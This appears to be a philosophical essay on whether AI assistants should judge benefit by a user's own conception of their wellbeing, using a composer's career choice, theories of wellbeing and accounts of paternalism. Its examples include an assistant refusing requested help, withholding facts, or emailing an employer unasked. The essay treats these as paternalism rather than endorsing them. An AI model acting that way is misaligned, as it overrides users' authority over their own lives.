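# Deferring to a user's own conception of their good under uncertainty about wellbeing

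## Three theories of wellbeing and a case on which they disagree

People consult AI assistants about decisions large enough to change their lives. Developers generally want these assistants to benefit the user, but philosophers disagree about what wellbeing is, so there is no settled standard of benefit. One proposal is to defer to each user's conception of their good, meaning their stated or implicit view of what makes their life go well for them. Most people have some such conception. An assistant that practises deference uses it to judge what benefits the person, rather than using its own conception or its developer's.

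Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean what is good for a person in itself, and not merely as a means to something else. This is broader than the everyday sense, which mostly has to do with health. Heathwood (2014), in *Subjective theories of well-being*, gives the example of a lottery win. If the win improves someone's life, it does so through its effects, such as being able to pay for college, and perhaps those effects matter only through further effects. Theories of wellbeing are about whatever is good in itself at the end of that chain. Being good for a person also differs from other kinds of goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good *for* the painting. Likewise, a donation to charity may be morally good while it remains an open question whether giving it was good for the donor.

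### Ines and her next two years

Ines, a composer, asks an assistant to help her plan the next two years. She can keep her present job, which is secure and pleasant. She can leave it to finish an opera, and live in poverty and anxiety while she does. Or she can move home, near her family and old friends, and teach part-time. She tells the assistant that achievement makes her life better for her, even in months when she neither enjoys the work nor wants to do it.

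Both halves of her problem are common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions a person who wonders whether a significant achievement is worth several years of considerable discomfort, and another who must weigh a highly paid job against distance from friends and family. To separate the philosophy from the forecasting, suppose for now that Ines and the assistant agree on the facts: the job would give her the most pleasant two years, she would finish the opera if she chose it, and moving home would give her the closest relationships and the best health. The remaining dispute is over which of these facts makes a life go better for the person living it, and by how much.

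Philosophers usually sort the answers into three families, a division that goes back to Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*.

### Hedonism

Hedonism is the theory that wellbeing consists only in pleasure and the absence of pain. Both terms are broad, covering quiet contentment and dread as well as bodily sensation. The theory is intuitive. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) notes that agony is bad primarily because of how it feels, and that it seems strange that something a person never experiences could affect how well they fare.

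The standard objection to hedonism is the experience machine, a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The machine gives its user any experiences they like, such as writing a great novel, and the user does not know that none of it is happening. A hedonist has to hold that plugging in for life would make one's life go better, provided the experiences are pleasant enough, and most people recoil from that. The objection is not decisive, since hedonists can reply that people get more pleasure from reading or playing games when they value these things for their own sake, so hedonism itself gives us reason to have the intuitions that count against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes quick dismissals of hedonism based on the machine as methodologically unsound.

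Hedonism favours the job for Ines. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their duration and intensity, and by that measure two years of pleasant days beat two years of worry about rent. We can suppose the brief joy of the premiere does not make up the difference.

The answer is less clear on some related theories. John Stuart Mill added a third measure, quality, on which the pleasures of composing might outrank a larger quantity of office contentment. Parfit describes a version he calls Preference-Hedonism, on which one experience is better for a person than another if the person prefers it. His example is Freud, who refused pain-killing drugs near the end of his life because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. Ines's case differs from Freud's because, in her bad months, she does not want the state of mind she is in. Preference-Hedonism would count in the opera's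 favor only the months in which she prefers being at work on it, torment included, to the alternatives.

### Desire theory

According to desire theory, wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, or would want if informed. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) calls it perhaps the most popular theory of wellbeing. It is popular partly because economists found pleasure hard to measure and hoped that choices would reveal preferences. The better reason is an intuition, which Heathwood takes from the philosopher Peter Railton, that what is good for a person must connect with something the person would find at least somewhat compelling if rational and aware. A theory on which their good could leave them wholly unmoved would be, in Railton's phrase, "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Desire theory also copes with the experience machine, because people want to write a novel and the machine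 would give them only the experience of writing one.

A familiar objection to desire theories is that people want things that do them no good. Someone may want to eat a dish without knowing that it will cause a severe allergic reaction. Many desire theorists respond by counting only the desires a person would have if they knew the relevant facts. Heathwood doubts that this restriction is necessary, since eating the dish can be good in itself and still bad on balance because the reaction frustrates so many other desires. Nor does full information remove every odd case. John Rawls imagined a person who knows the alternatives and still prefers to spend life counting blades of grass. A desire theorist must either accept that this is the best life for that person or find a reason to discount the desire that doesn't depend on a judgement about what is worth wanting. Such cases reflect an older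 worry, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry traces to Aristotle, that the theory has the explanation backwards. People want to write a great novel because they think it worth doing, rather than thinking it worth doing because it would satisfy a desire.

Suppose that when Ines considers her life as a whole, she most wants to have finished the opera, and that she clearly understands the poverty involved. Desire theory then favours the opera if the desires that count are those about her life as a whole. On a Summative theory, we instead add up all of a person's fulfilled desires, weighted by strength, and subtract the frustrated ones. Every day in the second winter, Ines sits at her desk wanting sleep, money and to be doing almost anything else, so the total might well favour the job.

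Parfit gives a reason to distrust such totals. He imagines a drug, always in supply, that brings no pleasure but each morning creates an extremely strong desire for another injection. Anyone addicted to it would fulfil a very strong desire every day for life. The Summative theory therefore implies that the addiction benefits them, which Parfit finds implausible. He prefers Global theories, which count only preferences about one's whole life or about some part of it considered as a whole. These theories exclude the addict's morning cravings, because the person already took them into account in preferring not to be addicted. They also exclude Ines's winter cravings, so long as she foresaw them when she formed her preference. The global version of desire theory is the one that clearly favours the opera.

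### Objective-list theory

The third family of theories holds that some things are good for a person whether or not they want or enjoy them. Parfit's sample list includes knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty. The bad things include being deceived and losing one's liberty or dignity. Other lists add friendship, health and success.

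The strongest support for such a list comes from cases in which a person has all the pleasure and satisfied desire one could ask for and still seems badly off. Thomas Nagel described an intelligent person whom a brain injury reduces to the mental condition of a contented infant. A custodian satisfies every desire the person still has. The person does not mind, but Nagel thought that most people would regard this as a severe misfortune for the person, and not only for family and friends. Someone who agrees will find it hard to say what the misfortune is without mentioning something like knowledge or rational activity.

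Railton's point about alienation is also an objection to objective list theories. In Heathwood's example, Henry reads in a philosophy book that knowledge is a basic good and dutifully learns a great deal of entomology. He gets nothing out of it, because he does not care about insects, never will, and has no use for what he has learned. If knowledge belongs on the list, Henry is better off, but many readers will think that he plainly is not. The common complaint that such theories are élitist is weaker than it sounds, since an élitist theory could still be true, and a list can include reflectively directing one's own life.

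If an objective list gives the most weight to close relationships and health, Ines should move home. Two years near the people who know her best, with time to teach and to sleep, would do more for her wellbeing than finishing the score while living a strained, solitary life. This conclusion depends on the weights. Achievement is also on many lists, and a theorist who ranked it above friendship would conclude that she should return to the opera. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the questions of what belongs on the list, who gets to decide, and whether it is permissible to disregard a person's preferences as misguided when they do not match it. These questions remain unsettled. Below, "the objective list" refers to the one that favours the move home.

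### What Ines herself thinks

Ines and the global desire theorist both choose the opera, but for different reasons. Ines thinks the achievement is good for her and would remain so even during a month when she didn't want it, whereas the desire theorist thinks the opera is good for her because she wants it. Her view sounds more like an objective list theory, except that she makes the claim only about her own life.

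Her view also conflicts with the compromise that Parfit suggests at the end of his discussion. On that view, pleasure and worthwhile activity each have little value alone, and what is good for someone is to have both together, by engaging in a worthwhile activity while strongly wanting to do so. If that is right, the bad months do Ines little or no good while they last. A subjectivist might still count those months as good for her. Heathwood includes valuing a thing, and believing it valuable, among the favourable attitudes on which wellbeing might depend, and Ines values achievement even when she has stopped wanting to work. So she may be right about her own good on one theory, wrong on another, and right on a third for reasons she would reject.

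### Acting before the dispute ends

Heathwood concludes that philosophers do not agree on which kind of theory is correct, or on which version of any kind is best. It is therefore sensible for a developer, or for an assistant if it has attitudes, to believe these theories only partially. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). One can have credences about ordinary facts, such as whether Ines will finish the opera in two years, and about theories, such as whether hedonism is true. More information about Ines improves the first kind of credence but does very little to improve the second.

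Often this does no harm. The Happier Lives Institute observes that a person who is happy, successful, wise and loved has high wellbeing on every plausible theory, and some acts are harmful on all of them. An assistant can warn a user about an allergen without knowing which theory is correct. But the theories disagree about some ordinary things. High income, for instance, raises people's satisfaction with their lives, which is roughly what matters on a global desire theory, more than it raises their moment-to-moment happiness. Ines has to choose among three options, and each theory ranks a different one first.

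The assistant can't easily avoid taking a side. If it does whatever Ines asks, it treats her latest instruction as the measure of her good, which is a crude desire theory, and in a bad month the instruction may be to help her give up. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* suggests laying out several plans with different trade-offs and letting the user choose. That is a good way to begin, but somebody still has to decide which trade-offs the plans show and which plan comes first. Once Ines has chosen, the assistant has to judge whether a month with no income and one finished scene counts as progress. It also has to decide what to remember. If she writes in January that the opera is the point of her life and in March that she hates it, a program that stores her goals must record one remark as the goal and the other as a mood, or keep both and decide later which to act on.

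Planning, advising and remembering therefore all presuppose some standard of benefit, whether or not anyone has written it down. According to the same study, any metric of wellbeing also carries assumptions about what wellbeing is, and developers should state theirs. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, goes further and denies that anyone who steers an AI system can occupy a "view from nowhere".

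That leaves roughly three standards to choose from. The developer could build in the theory of wellbeing it finds most convincing. One way to do this is through a document like Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, which sets out the values and behaviour the company wants and which Anthropic states directly shapes how the model behaves. According to Lawfare, that constitution includes individual wellbeing and people's autonomy among at least fourteen values for Claude to weigh against one another. Listing wellbeing does not by itself settle which theory of it to apply, so a developer could fill that gap with the theory it favours. Alternatively, the assistant could hedge by weighing the verdicts of several theories instead of following one, which requires a way to score Ines's options on each theory and a rule for combining the scores.

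The assistant could instead defer to Ines, which is the proposal at issue here. The best-known model of deference comes from public policy. The philosophers Haybron and Tiberius argue that a government that sets out to promote wellbeing should promote what its intended beneficiaries see as good for them, without assuming any view of what wellbeing is. More precisely, they think it should promote the values that people see as bearing on their wellbeing, as distinct from their mere preferences. An assistant that followed this principle would help Ines plan for the opera because she regards achievement as good for her, no matter how much credence it gave to hedonism. If she had told it that she wanted only a pleasant life for the next two years, it would help her keep the job.

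## What counts as a user's own conception of their good

To defer to Ines, an assistant first has to work out which of the things she says, does and feels express her view of her own good, and most of them don't. On Monday she asks it for a two-year budget, which she could want for any number of reasons. Last spring she turned down a teaching post near her parents, but choices depend on what is available. The post was full-time, and she might have taken a smaller one. In February she wants to read every review of a rival's premiere, and stays up until two in the morning doing it. The desire is strong, but she doesn't think more nights like that would make her life better.

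A feeling of satisfaction is easy to mistake for a conception of one's good. After Sunday lunch with her family, Ines feels content with her life, and an assistant might take that feeling as her judgement of how her life is going. Plant (2025), in *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?*, distinguishes the judgement that one's life is going well from the pleasant feeling that usually comes with it. He thinks one could in theory occur without the other, but that they seem inseparable in practice. Ines may be an exception, since a year into the opera she could judge that her life was going well by her own standards without feeling at all content.

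She also has moral values. She thinks she should send part of her income to her brother, who is out of work, and she would do it even if it made her own life slightly worse.

### Personal welfare values

In *Well-Being Policy*, Haybron and Tiberius (2015) use the term "personal welfare values" for the attitudes a helper should go by. On their account, to value anything is to have a robust attitude in its favour and to take it to give one reasons. A robust attitude lasts through changes of mood and circumstance. People who take something to give them reasons treat it as counting for or against what they do, and would stand by that on reflection. Ines's late-night urge to read reviews fails the second condition. Her attitude to achievement meets both, because it survives her bad months and she treats achievement as a reason to give up a salary.

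Personal welfare values are the values that a person sees as bearing on their own wellbeing. A dissident might keep publishing although she knows she will go to prison for it, because she values the cause more than anything else. If all her values counted towards her wellbeing, a helper who advanced the cause would be making her better off even while bringing her closer to arrest. She would disagree, because she sees herself as sacrificing a good life with her children for something that matters more. Counting only her welfare values fits her view, since they include her children's company but not the cause.

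Another dissident might do exactly the same things but think a life of silence would be worse for her than prison. For her the cause is a welfare value, and she makes no sacrifice overall, but nobody could tell this from her behavior alone.

The case also shows that a helper needs more than a standard of benefit. An assistant that steered the first dissident towards safety because it ranks higher by her own welfare values would be using those values against her. If she asks for help with a pamphlet, the assistant can have reasons to help that have nothing to do with benefiting her. The same goes for the money Ines sends her brother.

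### Ends, means and facts

The assistant should defer to Ines about what is good for her in itself, but not about how the world is or which steps will get her what she values. Suppose she plans to resign because an opera house has offered her a commission, and the assistant discovers that the offer letter is a fraud. The assistant should tell her. The news is important by her own conception of her good, because she values a finished opera and was about to stake two years on a false belief.

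Even theories that give a person's attitudes a large role in wellbeing don't imply that those attitudes change the facts. *Hedonic Subjectivism* (Pallies, 2025) defends the view that something is good for a person when they are disposed to take pleasure in it. Pallies allows that people can take pleasure in things that don't exist, as when he daydreams about having a flying car. On his view, the car would be good for him, but he still doesn't have one. Ines's delight in the commission is similar.

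Most desire theorists count only desires for things as ends, because getting something wanted only as a means can seem to be no benefit at all. Pallies describes someone who wants a carnival ticket only in order to go to the carnival, gets the ticket, and then can't go. Likewise, if Ines wants a commission only so that she can finish her opera, a real commission that leaves her no time to write it does nothing for her. But someone could enjoy simply having the ticket, and Ines could value the recognition that a commission brings. To sort her ends from her means, the assistant has to know why she wants each thing, since the same thing can be either.

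Some means are also part of the end. The assistant might offer to write the orchestration itself, which would bring the premiere forward by a year. This is an efficient plan if Ines's end is for her opera to exist, but if she wants to have composed one, it takes away part of what she wanted. When the means aren't part of her end, the assistant can disagree with her about them. She believes she has to resign to write, and it can point out that her employer offers unpaid leave.

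### Pragmatic and substantive subjectivism

Haybron and Tiberius call their position pragmatic subjectivism. It holds that anyone trying to benefit people should use those people's own standards, whatever wellbeing really is. Substantive subjectivism is a claim about what wellbeing is, namely that what is good for a person depends on that person's attitudes. One can accept either view without the other. A convinced hedonist who runs a hospice might give each patient the last weeks that the patient thinks best. A desire theorist in a finance ministry might aim at higher incomes because it costs too much to find out what everyone wants.

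The difference matters because Plant argues forcefully against one kind of substantive subjectivism, life-satisfaction theory, which holds that a person's wellbeing consists in their overall judgement of how their life is going. Social scientists commonly measure this by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10, and the UK Treasury uses it as its main measure when it appraises policies by their effect on wellbeing. Plant asks why such a judgement should be good for the person who makes it. If it is good because it feels good, then other pleasant feelings should count too, and the theory becomes hedonism. The only other explanation he finds is that people have authority over what makes their own lives go well.

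Plant then argues that life-satisfaction theory coincides with the global desire theory. He sees no way for me to judge how my life is going overall except by comparing it with how I want it to go overall. One might object that satisfaction is a state of mind, whereas a desire is fulfilled only if the world is a certain way. Plant replies that each theory has a version that depends only on states of mind and a version that also depends on the world. Some desire theorists think that what matters is believing one has what one wants, while L. W. Sumner, the leading defender of life-satisfaction theory, discounts satisfaction that rests on false information.

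The two theories may still differ in Ines's case. Late in the second winter, she could judge that finishing the opera would make her life better but no longer want to finish it, even when she thinks about her life as a whole. Plant's earlier working paper, *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, offers an answer. It describes global desires as what people truly want once they have evaluated their urges by some standard. If so, Ines still has the global desire, but the two theories then coincide partly because of how Plant defines a desire.

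In the working paper, Plant also argues that this combined view is the only one on which a person decides what makes their life go well. He imagines a painter, poor and miserable, who judges this life to be better for him than accountancy. A hedonist must say that the painter would be better off as an accountant if that would make him happier, whatever he thinks. A desire theorist who adds up all desires must say that Parfit's addict benefits from each morning's injection, even if the addict protests. Plant reserves "subjectivism" for the view on which the painter's own judgement settles which life is better for him. Pallies uses the word more broadly, for any theory on which our attitudes can affect what is good for us, including theories that also recognise objective goods, so Plant's objections do not apply to every theory that Pallies would call subjectivist.

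Plant's main objection is that this view makes wellbeing whimsical. Suppose you decided yesterday that all that matters is having studied some philosophy, which you have done, and you decide today that all that matters is being King of England, which you are not. On this view, your wellbeing has dropped from the maximum to the minimum overnight, although only your opinion has changed. It also follows that anyone can have a perfect life by deciding that they have one.

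A defender can try to restrict which things may matter, but that takes away the authority the theory was meant to give the person. Requiring sincerity doesn't obviously help either. Plant describes a gay man who grew up in a deeply religious family and can't shake the belief that his actions are wrong, though he would like to. If his sincere beliefs settle how well his life is going, then it is going badly, and it is odd to call him the authority when he can't change that verdict. I think this step is weaker than the rest, since a global desire theorist can say that our good depends on our attitudes without saying that we choose them.

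The other objection is that dogs and infants do not judge their lives as a whole. If wellbeing consisted in such judgements, setting fire to a dog would not make the dog worse off, which is absurd.

Even if Plant is right about all this, pragmatic subjectivism can survive, because it is a rule for the people and systems that try to help Ines, not a claim that her opinion is the source of her good. It can therefore include restrictions that would undermine a theory on which she has the final say. An assistant can wait for a value to prove robust before acting on it, and ignore a passion for the crown that lasts a day. It can also accept her standard without accepting every judgment she makes by it. If she says her life is perfect but has not touched the opera she cares about, the assistant still has something to help with by her own standard. The rule also does not imply that creatures without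 standards, such as dogs and infants, cannot be harmed; their carers need a different rule.

Plant leaves room for this position in the working paper, where he allows that democratic legitimacy or justice may require us to respect people's views of what makes their lives go best, even when we believe they would be better off if we did not. But his argument removes the simplest defence of deference, which is that whatever users believe about their own good is true because they believe it. Haybron and Tiberius appeal to respect for persons instead.

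### Users who have no answer

Some users have no view for an assistant to defer to. In a passage that Plant discusses, Haybron doubts that most people have a well-defined notion of what matters to them and how to add it all up. Plant replies that this is no problem for life-satisfaction theory, since people may add it up however they like. The reply doesn't help an assistant that needs to know how much of her health Ines would give up to finish a score, because she may never have decided.

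People can lack a view of their own good to different degrees. A man who has never put his view into words may still be proud of certain years of his life and regret others for consistent reasons. He then has an implicit conception, which the assistant can try to find. If a woman cares about her friends and about quiet but can't rank the two, the assistant still has reason to drop plans that offer neither. But an eighteen-year-old, or someone whose plans have all collapsed after a bereavement, may not have a conception for the assistant to defer to. The assistant can describe different ways of living and suggest trying some on a small scale, but its choice of examples will influence the view the person forms, so it shouldn't later treat that view as something it merely discovered. In the meantime, it can help with things that are good on every plausible theory of wellbeing, such as sleep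 and company.

Other users say that they want whatever is really good for them. One version of this is harmless. *Can I Get A Little Less Satisfaction, Please?* (Plant, 2020, draft) takes up a suggestion from Roger Crisp about people who deny that their good is whatever they think it is. Such a person might say that their good consists in happiness, and would do so whatever they thought. Subjectivists and hedonists agree that happiness makes this person's life go well, and disagree only about why. An assistant that defers to this person can aim at happiness without settling that disagreement. Ines is in the same position, with achievement in place of happiness.

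The hard case is the user who wants what is really good for her but has no idea what that is. The standard she endorses is the correct theory of wellbeing, and nobody knows which theory that is. An assistant that defers to her still has some credence in each of the three families of theories and needs another way to choose among them. Unlike Ines, she has no view of her own for the assistant to override, so she has left it free to apply its developer's favourite theory. But she asked for what is good, which may not be what the developer believes is good, so an assistant that answers as a hedonist should tell her so and mention that philosophers disagree.

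She may also turn out to have a view after all. If she is appalled when the assistant recommends that she give up music and move home, the assistant learns something about her conception of her own good that she couldn't have told it beforehand.

### How an assistant could learn a user's conception

Haybron and Tiberius (2012), in *Normative Foundations for Well-Being Policy*, suggest several ways to find out what people value. They conclude that none of these is canonical and that what a person values will often remain partly indeterminate. An assistant can ask the user what they value, infer it from how the user behaves with the assistant, or study long records of the user's activity elsewhere.

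Asking users is the most direct way to learn their conception of their good. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that asking works well when a system can't reliably infer someone's preferences, but that people often struggle to articulate their needs and motives. The wording of the question also affects the answer. Ines may report a craving if the assistant asks what she wants, but she is more likely to give her conception of her good if it asks what would make the next two years go well for her.

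Even an accurate ranking of options doesn't show how good or bad each one would be for the person. Pallies imagines two violinists who both prefer that the guests at a party listen to them. The newcomer expects to be ignored, so an attentive audience would be a dream come true. The diva takes attention for granted and would find it a tragedy to be ignored. Pallies concludes that the same outcome can be very good for one of them and merely not bad for the other. So if Ines ranks the opera first, the assistant should also ask whether finishing it would be wonderful or failing to finish it would be unbearable. If she mostly dreads failure, she might prefer a shorter piece that she is sure to complete.

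Inferring a user's values from their conduct takes no effort from the user and can pick up things they would not think to mention. Chatbots with a memory feature already do some of this. But they see only a small part of a person's life, and conduct is a poor guide to people's values when they act against those values. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a student who has ChatGPT complete her homework although she wants to master the subject. A system that learned only from her conduct would offer to do more of her homework.

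Their own method infers motives from longer records. The software takes screenshots as a person works, and a language model uses them to describe what the person is doing. A second model groups a day's descriptions by recurring patterns and tensions, and proposes a motive that would explain each group. A single description can support several motives. The software then repeats the procedure on the results from several days to separate lasting motives from passing ones.

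In the first of two tests by Zhao and colleagues, nine people recorded their screens for at least four days and then rated statements about themselves from −3 to +3. Half the statements came from the new method and half from an existing one that stays closer to observed behaviour. Across 174 ratings, the new method scored 1.17 on depth, meaning whether a statement revealed something important about who the person was, and the existing method scored −0.37. The new method scored lower on accuracy, 1.30 against 1.72. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the new method added depth without losing accuracy. That conclusion is too strong for a sample of nine people, since the results are also compatible with a modest loss.

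The second experiment tested whether knowing a person's motives leads to better help. Twelve other people rated 140 proposed actions across 35 of their own tasks, on a scale from 1 to 7. The software based half the actions on motives it had inferred and the other half only on facts about the task. One participant was writing a report on AI and social media. The version with only the task facts offered her an outline. The other version had inferred that she switched between apps when her work felt uncertain, and it offered to divide the report into small steps with planned breaks. Actions based on motives scored higher for meeting underlying needs, at 4.60 against 3.84 (p = 0.01). Both kinds scored 4.87 for short-term usefulness.

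This is some evidence that software can identify why people do things, but weaker evidence that it can identify what they think is good for them. One participant learned that he often judged himself by Instagram likes, competitive coding rankings and his peers' salaries. That can be a correct account of his motives even if he thinks his life would go better without all three. Zhao and colleagues did not ask participants what makes their lives go well, so the accuracy ratings don't show whether the software had identified it. The ratings of underlying needs come closer to showing this, but they concerned needs related to a particular task.

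The software also made errors. One woman found that several statements described her only as she was during spring break, when the software had observed her. The software also flagged as a problem that a man's cooking with friends competed with his research. He agreed that the two competed but not that this was bad for him, although the statement had made him wonder whether his life was in disarray because he cooked too much. The software had added a standard of its own to its description of his motives.

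Zhao and colleagues suggest combining observation with interviews, which would suit an assistant that defers to its user. Four days of screenshots from February would show Ines reading reviews of her rival at two in the morning, and the software might correctly infer that she compares herself with other composers. The assistant could tell her what it had noticed and ask whether she valued doing this or wanted help to stop.

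## The argument from respect for autonomy

Even if the assistant has learned what Ines thinks is good for her, it still needs a reason to go by her view rather than by the best-supported theory of wellbeing. Haybron and Tiberius think the reason is respect for persons. Competent adults are entitled to run their own lives, and anyone who tries to benefit an adult by a standard the adult doesn't share takes over part of running that adult's life. People often make a similar complaint about paternalism, but philosophers define paternalism in several ways, and some things an assistant might do are paternalistic only on some of those definitions.

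### What paternalism is

Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2005) describes paternalism as interfering with someone against their will on the grounds that this will make them better off or protect them from harm. Later versions of the entry give three conditions. One party acts paternalistically towards another if, by an act or omission, it interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy, does so without their consent, and does so only because it believes this will promote their welfare, interests, values or good.

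Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a looser definition. Interfering with a person's decision-making is enough, even if it doesn't restrict their liberty, and the interference need only be contrary or indifferent to their values. So the assistant treats Ines paternalistically if, for her own good, it steers her towards the most pleasant plan and ignores what she said about achievement, even if she doesn't object or notice.

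Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong think that paternalism need not involve interference. On Shiffrin's account, people act paternalistically when they substitute their own judgement or agency for someone else's, on matters that are the other person's to control, because they consider their own superior. On Quong's account, a paternalist tries to promote someone's good because they think that person is bad at doing so, even with the relevant information. For example, a man might give his sister grocery vouchers because he thinks she would waste cash. He takes nothing away from her, and she can refuse the vouchers, so he does nothing paternalistic by Dworkin's conditions. Shiffrin and Quong can still explain why she might resent the gift.

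Volberg (2015), in *Implications of Paternalism and Buck-passing*, objects that if paternalism is wrong unless justified, and we have a duty to reduce the amount of wrong in the world, Quong's account places impossible demands on us. These accounts are also hard to apply to an assistant, because it is unclear whether a language model has opinions about anyone's abilities. But its developers do have such opinions, and these can make an assistant's refusal paternalistic whether or not the model shares them. For example, a company might make its assistant withhold information about loans because the company thinks users can't manage money.

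In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) defines soft paternalism as the doctrine that paternalism can be justified only if the person did not choose the restricted action in a substantially voluntary way. Hard paternalism also permits some interference with fully voluntary choices. In Mill's example, a man is about to cross a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe. A soft paternalist may hold him back long enough to tell him. If he still wants to cross, only a hard paternalist may keep holding him back.

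Ben-Moshe also distinguishes internal from external paternalism, which matters more for deference. Paternalism is internal if it treats a person's judgements as mistaken by a standard within her own evaluative point of view, which includes her "true" or "ideal" self, and external if the standard is wholly outside it. Suppose Ines, short of money in her first winter on the opera, agrees to teach so many pupils that she has no time to compose. The assistant's paternalism is internal if it refuses to put more lessons in her calendar because of what she has said about achievement, but external if it refuses to help her resign because, by a hedonist standard, her present job is better for her.

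Deference rules out the appeal to hedonism, but the assistant could still refuse the lessons by using Ines's own standard. Anyone who thinks that this refusal is also wrong needs a further principle about leaving people's choices alone even when they choose badly by their own standards.

### Informing, advising, refusing and acting

Ines asks the assistant to write her letter of resignation. The assistant could do any of the following for her own good, and the accounts classify these actions differently.

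| What the assistant does | Dworkin's conditions | Shiffrin's account | Quong's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her that her employer offers unpaid leave | Not paternalistic | Not paternalistic | Not paternalistic |
| Advises her not to resign | Not paternalistic | Paternalistic only if it puts its judgement in place of hers | Paternalistic only if it acts from doubt about her ability to decide well |
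| Refuses to write the letter | Usually not, since she can write it herself | Paternalistic if it thinks it knows better | Paternalistic if it acts from the same doubt |
| Emails her employer, without asking her, to say she is staying | Paternalistic | Paternalistic if it thinks it knows better | Paternalistic if it acts from the same doubt |

Giving information can interfere with someone who has asked not to hear it. For example, if Ines says she doesn't want to see her bank balance before noon, the assistant interferes by telling her the figure each morning. Leaving out a relevant fact to influence her decision would also interfere with her autonomy, even if everything the assistant told her was true. A refusal limits a person more if she can't do the task without help. If the assistant refuses to help Ines with a letter because it libels her manager, the refusal isn't paternalistic on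 any of these accounts, because it isn't for her sake.

The accounts disagree most about refusals. Cholbi (2016) points out that the standard characterisation of paternalism doesn't specify which of a person's capacities paternalism interferes with, and finds two competing answers in Mill. One is liberty of action. If that were the only one, refusing to write the letter would hardly matter, because Ines could type it herself in ten minutes. If paternalism can also interfere with her judgement, the refusal can wrong her even though it barely slows her down.

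In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on paternalism, Dworkin recommends choosing an analysis of the concept to suit the problem. One analysis might suit doctors and patients, and another the question of whether a state should ban unhealthy foods. The judgement-based accounts are more useful for assistants, because assistants rarely force anyone to do anything but constantly choose what to show, recommend and leave out.

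### The case for using the beneficiary's standard

Haybron and Tiberius start from the widely accepted premise that competent adults have authority over their own affairs. Dworkin's 1972 essay *Paternalism* starts from a similar principle of Mill's. Having authority over something doesn't require being right about it. A homeowner has the authority to choose what colour to paint her bedroom even if she has bad taste.

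The next step in the argument is that benefiting someone means making them better off, which requires a standard of "better". The plan a helper favours can depend on the standard used, as with Ines's three options.

The most contentious premise is that imposing someone else's standard on a person takes over part of their authority. Suppose a ministry decides that pleasure is what matters in life, and redesigns a town's schools and working hours to produce more of it. One resident is an Aristotelian, who thinks that excellence makes a life good. The ministry doesn't forbid her anything, but it claims to be acting for her benefit, and it has decided on her behalf what her life should aim at. If that decision was hers to make, the ministry has taken over part of her authority, even if it leaves all her other decisions to her.

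This argument leads Haybron and Tiberius to pragmatic subjectivism, the view that the ministry should promote pleasure for hedonists and excellence for Aristotelians. The argument counts equally against a ministry run by desire theorists. If an Aristotelian thinks that many of her desires have nothing to do with her good, giving her whatever she most wants still substitutes an official's theory for hers, even if it sounds more respectful than giving her pleasure. The ministry should therefore go by her personal welfare values.

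The conclusion applies only to policies that aim at wellbeing. Haybron and Tiberius assume that some of these policies are legitimate and ask which standard they should use. A government that only kept the peace would not violate the principle. They also suggest that pragmatic subjectivism strengthens the case for such policies, which makes sense because one common fear is that officials will use them to tell people how to live.

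People's actual opinions can rest on ignorance, so the test is whether the beneficiaries would consent to the policy if they were moderately informed and reflective. This corrects for ignorance without handing authority back to the official. Some idealisation is needed because otherwise a person who had misread a leaflet could fail to consent to a policy that serves everything she cares about. But if the test assumed she was perfectly informed and wise, a hedonist official could say that such a person would be a hedonist and would therefore consent to his plans. A moderately informed Ines knows what rent costs and has thought about her bad months, but is still recognisably herself.

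The argument also explains why an imposed standard could be wrong even if it does no damage. An official who replaces a citizen's standard with his own expresses the idea that her view of her own life ranks below his, which Haybron and Tiberius call "expressive subordination". Suppose the assistant quietly plans Ines's two years around her present job, and she ends up happier than she would have been with the opera. If she found out, she could still object that it had treated her as someone whose view didn't count.

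A critic can reply that a well-founded judgement about a person's abilities isn't insulting merely because it is negative. If Ines adds up her rent wrongly, an assistant that corrects the total doesn't demean her. This reply works for arithmetic, which has right answers and reliable ways of finding them. It is weaker for theories of wellbeing, because an official who claims to know better than the Aristotelian what makes a life good has no comparable evidence. But this defence depends on our present uncertainty. If philosophers proved hedonism, the official's judgement would be well founded, and the argument would have to rest on authority alone.

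In *Against Autonomy*, Conly directly challenges people's authority over their own choices. Drawing on behavioural economics and social psychology, she argues that people are so often irrational that their autonomous choices undercut their own goals, and that in many cases a government would advance those goals better by preventing people from acting on those choices. This threatens pragmatic subjectivism less than it first appears to, because a government can override people's choices while still judging their good by their own standard. For example, a government persuaded by Conly might ban cigarettes because most smokers care more about a long life than about smoking. Someone can therefore accept Conly's case for coercion, and so deny that adults have full authority over their choices, but still hold that they have authority over what counts as their good.

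### From governments to assistants

Haybron and Tiberius confine their claim to governments, which coerce and tax. An Aristotelian citizen has to help fund a government programme that promotes pleasure whether or not she agrees with it, and she would have to move away to escape it. An assistant doesn't coerce or tax its users, who can close the program or switch to another company's. If imposing a standard is wrong only because of the force behind it, the argument doesn't apply to assistants.

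Expressive subordination is objectionable even without force, and one choice by a developer can affect far more people than most ministries govern. Laukkonen and colleagues cite figures of more than one billion people a month using standalone AI systems and more than two billion using Google's AI search summaries. A friend with eccentric ideas about the good life influences a handful of people, who have other friends to disagree with him. If a widely used assistant gives extra weight to comfort whenever someone asks about leaving a job, it pushes millions of people in the same direction, and each of them sees only ordinary advice.

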